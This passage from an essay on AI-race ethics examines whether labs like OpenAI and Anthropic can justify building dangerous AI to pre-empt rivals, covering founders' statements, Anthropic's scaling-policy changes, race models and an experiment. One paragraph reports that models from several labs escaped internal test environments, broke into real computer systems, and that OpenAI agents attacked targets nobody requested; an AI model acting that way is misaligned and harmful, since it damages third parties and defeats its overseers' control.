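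Bostrom would say that the patient is ill whether or not anybody is building AI, because the patient will eventually die of something else. A careful lab could give the same reply, but it would no longer be arguing that it should build AI to displace a rival's. Curing disease would be a reason to build even without a rival, and a reckless developer could give the same reason.

It is also not always a reason to build now. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety research lowers the risk of launching each year, while people die of other causes at about 2.5 per cent a year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, the first year's delay reduces it by only one percentage point, and launching at once gives the longest life expectancy. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls at the same rate, waiting about nine years is best. The model counts only people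 who are alive now. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely and future generations count too.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm, for instance by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or into secret government programmes. If that happened, the careful lab would have stopped while its more reckless rivals carried on. So a lab may reasonably doubt that it can bring about the "nobody builds" option. But whether governments adopt a workable ban depends partly on what the leading companies tell them, so a company that lobbies against every such proposal can't then claim that it has to build because no ban exists.

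## OpenAI and Anthropic: labs founded to get ahead of less careful ones

When a bystander turns the trolley, it stops heading for the five. A lab that builds dangerous AI to pre-empt a rival does something similar only if the rival's system also stops being a danger. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic believed AI would be safer if they were among those leading its development, and both companies have now existed long enough for us to compare that belief with what happened.

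### What the founders said

In May 2015, about six months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, made public in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is a short version of the pre-emption argument. Because Altman named Google as the rival, readers can check whether Google held back from developing AI.

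In its 2018 Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI has not yet done this for any project. The promise is the kind of exit strategy Saunders asks for, except that OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify.

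Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, then left and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the plan was for Anthropic to publish its safety methods, attract good people by behaving responsibly and argue for sensible rules. Other companies would then have to match it, making the whole industry less dangerous than if Anthropic didn't exist. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

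If we take Amodei at his word, he is relying on influence rather than trying to displace other American labs, so Anthropic's case was never much like turning a trolley. But he uses the pre-emption argument about governments. In the same essay, he rejects a halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he says that not building the technology might leave it in their hands.

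That version has its own problems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American attempt to win such a race could provoke one. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls on China. The more he can rely on them to hold China back without anyone building a dangerous system, the less he needs the pre-emption argument.

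### From a promise to pause to a six-week delay

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

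Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

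The argument for entering the race was now being used to justify staying in it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. This loss of trust hurts a company whose strategy is to set an example.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the new structure. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and puts its commitments related to competitors in an appendix. In June the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, Anthropic would pause only if its competitors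 at the frontier verifiably did the same. That condition depends on every leading rival, whereas Rotblat could leave the bomb project when a single rival dropped out.

Anthropic has sometimes held back without waiting for other labs to do the same. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay to the company's newest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards, had limited its own employees' use of the model, and might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones.

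The delay counts against the idea that competition makes any restraint impossible. It may not have cost Anthropic much, though, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Amodei still thinks a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but the people making that decision would be the ones with the most to lose by stopping.

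### Has any rival stood down?

OpenAI seems to have sped up Google, the lab that OpenAI's founders most wanted to get ahead of. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed out a chatbot of their own. Perhaps Google would have done this a year or two later anyway.

No leading developer has since withdrawn to make room for a more careful one. In September 2026, five leading developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with the chip company Nvidia. Several Chinese companies also build advanced models. Anthropic's commercial success hasn't removed any of its rivals. Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei's proposals, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

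Leads in this race are also short. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new flagship models within two weeks of each other. Companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model independently, have tended to be months rather than years behind the leaders. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model with open weights in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. Published weights can't be recalled, so a model would remain available even if its developer went out of business.

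This is hard to reconcile with the version of Tan's model in which the first lab to deploy takes everything. It doesn't rule out displacement later, since a much more capable system might give its owner a lead that nobody could close. Even if each attempt to get ahead had a 50% chance of displacing the rival, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. But nobody can point to a success, and a lab that assumes displacement is likely needs to explain why the next attempt would be different.

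There is a little evidence about whether the careful lab is more careful. In the summer of 2026, according to Johnson, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped from internal test environments, and some broke into real computer systems. Amodei was most alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He says that similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. His account is some evidence of a difference between the labs, though he is an interested party, and it is also evidence that Anthropic's own systems are dangerous.

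### What spread instead

Anthropic has a better record of influencing the field than of displacing rivals. OpenAI published a comparable safety framework three months after Anthropic's first one, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. GovAI says that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. However, sixteen companies also promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. Some of the spread may therefore be due to governments, and some to ideas already circulating in the field.

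Amodei describes one way competition can help. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give its competitors a false picture of what matters to recruits.

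The practices that spread most easily are those that don't slow anyone down. The 2026 Accord provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. It is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. About two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for outside evaluators to have employee-like access to the labs, so he may have influenced it, but the summer's incidents had also given everyone a reason to want more checking.

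Competition law could make it harder for companies to agree to slow down, even if they wanted to. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* explains that the law may treat an agreement to hold back a product as a restriction on output. Labs can ask for permission to coordinate, and Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024. Legal doubt is a fair excuse for not having signed a joint pause, but not for never having tried to get one.

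### Would it help if Anthropic stopped?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained in November 2025 why he was going to work for Anthropic. He thinks there is at least a one in ten chance that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future, and that nobody has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. In his view, benefits such as better medicine don't currently justify the risk, and the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

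Carlsmith thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to do this, including Anthropic. He also says that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, which again raises the problem of consent. But he does not think this means Anthropic should shut down on its own.

One objection is that every lab can reason this way, so none of them stops. The labs would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody raced. Some philosophers think that you should then act on the policy you would want everyone like you to follow. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will go ahead regardless. Their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning that might lead Anthropic to stop, so Anthropic can't treat its own restraint as a sign that they would stop too.

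He only guesses that Anthropic does more good than harm, mainly because a leading company can study dangerous models, share the evidence and support regulation. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic to do these things when they would severely damage its business. He can imagine a time when it should drop out of the race even if no other company does, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

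Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, goes further. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the AI race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because too many of the people in it have no wish to slow down. Some don't believe in the dangers and others may not care. If Anthropic quit, he thinks, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the field, he expects that progress would slow only slightly. (His wife is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a large financial interest in the company.)

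If Karnofsky is right that rivals will build dangerous AI whether or not the careful lab does, the second premise of the pre-emption argument holds. But the third premise is then doubtful, since people who would carry on if Anthropic quit are unlikely to give up just because a more responsible lab is ahead. Force, law or a lack of money might stop them.

Karnofsky wants Anthropic to invent safety measures that demand so little that even reluctant competitors will adopt them, so his plan doesn't need those competitors to give up. He compares this with campaigns that persuaded food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, which worked because the change cost little. By his estimate, about half the companies kept their promises, perhaps more. Such measures could make a rival's system less dangerous, but they won't help where safety requires a large sacrifice, such as waiting a year.

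Mowshowitz makes the most direct objection to the strategy. He argues that by racing to superintelligence to lead a race to the top, Anthropic encourages others to run both races. Amodei concedes much of this. He says that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company in second place can also push others to improve, though less powerfully. Anthropic therefore has to show that the extra influence it gets from leading justifies the extra speed. Mowshowitz doubts that it does, because he thinks the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are still woefully inadequate.

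Some evidence also suggests that rival labs' behaviour is less fixed than Karnofsky supposed. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for a slower pace. Their responses did not commit them to anything, and neither stopped building. But if they would slow down together, the race is at least partly a coordination problem, and a lab's willingness to go first matters more than Karnofsky allows.

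### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company competing with the other's. In every round, each player chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe one moved it a step and a half and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a one in five chance of ending the game. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

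A player who won after choosing unsafe development every time had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all earnings from the game, depending on the version. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. They did choose unsafe development less often in those two versions than in the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later.

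The more interesting results come from an exploratory analysis of 338 people in 172 pairs. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about twice as high after their opponent had made one. The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. Players who were ahead after a round in which both had chosen safely were less likely to make an unsafe choice next, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

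Even the finding about opponents is tentative. The link is weaker, and just misses the usual threshold for significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. And since everybody in the experiment had a rival, it can't show how people would have behaved without one.

If the pattern is real, it supports both sides of the argument about Anthropic, because a lab's competitors may rush when it rushes and take more care when it is visibly careful. However, the players risked only their own money. A company that endangers the public would not bear the whole loss itself, so it has less reason to be cautious.

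### Three labs and a shared catastrophe

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race in which everybody loses if anybody's system goes badly wrong. Three equally dangerous labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Going slowly gives safety research more time, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer.

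The danger accumulates month by month. If *H* is the total hazard, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a hazard of about 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance. Let *N* be the number of labs, *i* the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *s* the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and *k* the strength of the advantage from a head start. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

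*Ni* + *k*(*N* − 1)*s*.

With three labs, *i* = 0.0025, *k* = 0.075 and *s* = 0.5, this comes to about 0.083. If one rule bound all the labs and served their joint interest, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only *i*, or 0.0025. The first figure is higher partly because a lab acting alone counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, since the rest falls on its competitors. The lab also hopes to take the prize from them, whereas under a common rule somebody wins it whatever the speed.

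In the baseline, racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. They get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field within 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and sets the strength of competition to match that speed. If the baseline risk is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent.

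If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals also slow somewhat, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve. So Anthropic is right that stopping alone does far less than stopping together, but in this model it still makes the world safer. Anthropic's fear that stopping alone could make the world less safe depends on the remaining labs being more dangerous than the one that stops, and Gan assumes all labs are alike.

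The model's results are less favourable to a lab that joins the race. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan sets up this comparison so that extra labs add no danger at a given speed, which means the whole increase comes from everyone going faster. A newcomer would therefore raise the risk by speeding up the race, though it could offset some of that increase if it were much safer than the others.

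Spreading better safety practices helps less than one might hope. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk from racing would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the lower danger by racing faster. If they devoted the same 25 per cent to safety and followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 per cent.

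### How likely does displacement have to be?

The example of the two labs can now give an exact answer. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe from the rival's system, *c* the risk from the careful lab's, and *d* the chance that building displaces the rival. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk after the careful lab builds is

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)*r*.

Building lowers the risk if this is less than *r*, which is true when

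*d* > *c*(1 − *r*) / ((1 − *c*)*r*).

With *r* at 20 per cent and *c* at 5 per cent, the top of the fraction is 4 per cent, the chance that only the careful lab's system would cause a catastrophe. The bottom is 19 per cent, the chance that only the rival's would, in which case displacing the rival prevents the catastrophe. Dividing 4 by 19 gives about 21 per cent, and the lab needs a better chance than that of displacing its rival.

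The rival can react to the race in ways that raise the required chance of displacing it, *d*. If the race makes the rival careless enough to raise the risk from its system to 25 per cent whenever it isn't displaced, *d* has to be above about 37 per cent. Another developer may also take the rival's place. If the race has no effect on anyone's carelessness, but an equally reckless developer fills the gap half the time, *d* has to be about 42 per cent.

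In this calculation, a careful lab that displaces nobody still lowers the total risk if its example brings the risk from the rival's system down from 20 per cent to below about 15.8. Unlike displacement, influence can work on several rivals at once. With four independent rivals at 20 per cent each, the careful lab would only have to bring each of them down to just under 19 per cent to lower the total. This is the best numerical case for Anthropic's strategy. But if the careful lab's presence instead raised each rival's risk to 21 per cent, the total would go from about 59 per cent to 63. Nobody has measured these effects precisely enough to say which is happening.

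Suppose a lab has a 90 per cent chance of displacing its only rival, and so passes the test easily. The total risk drops from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. If only totals matter, that is an excellent reason to build. But sending a second trolley to stop the first also passes a test of this kind. The calculation adds up the remaining risk regardless of its source, and here most of that risk comes from a system that would not have existed if the careful lab had stayed out.

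Even if only one developer can be first, the lab creates a new danger before it knows whether it has beaten its rival. If the rival carries on, people face a 24 per cent risk instead of 20 per cent. By contrast, trying to redirect a threat with a switch that jams adds no danger.

A lab that relies on influencing its rivals is even less like the bystander who turns the trolley. The rivals' systems remain, perhaps in a safer form, and the lab adds its own. This might save lives if the rivals copy the lab's safety measures, but it doesn't redirect an existing threat.

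The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI is probably the closest thing to redirection in the two companies' history, because it took experienced people out of a project they had come to distrust. But OpenAI hired others and released ChatGPT the year after Anthropic began.
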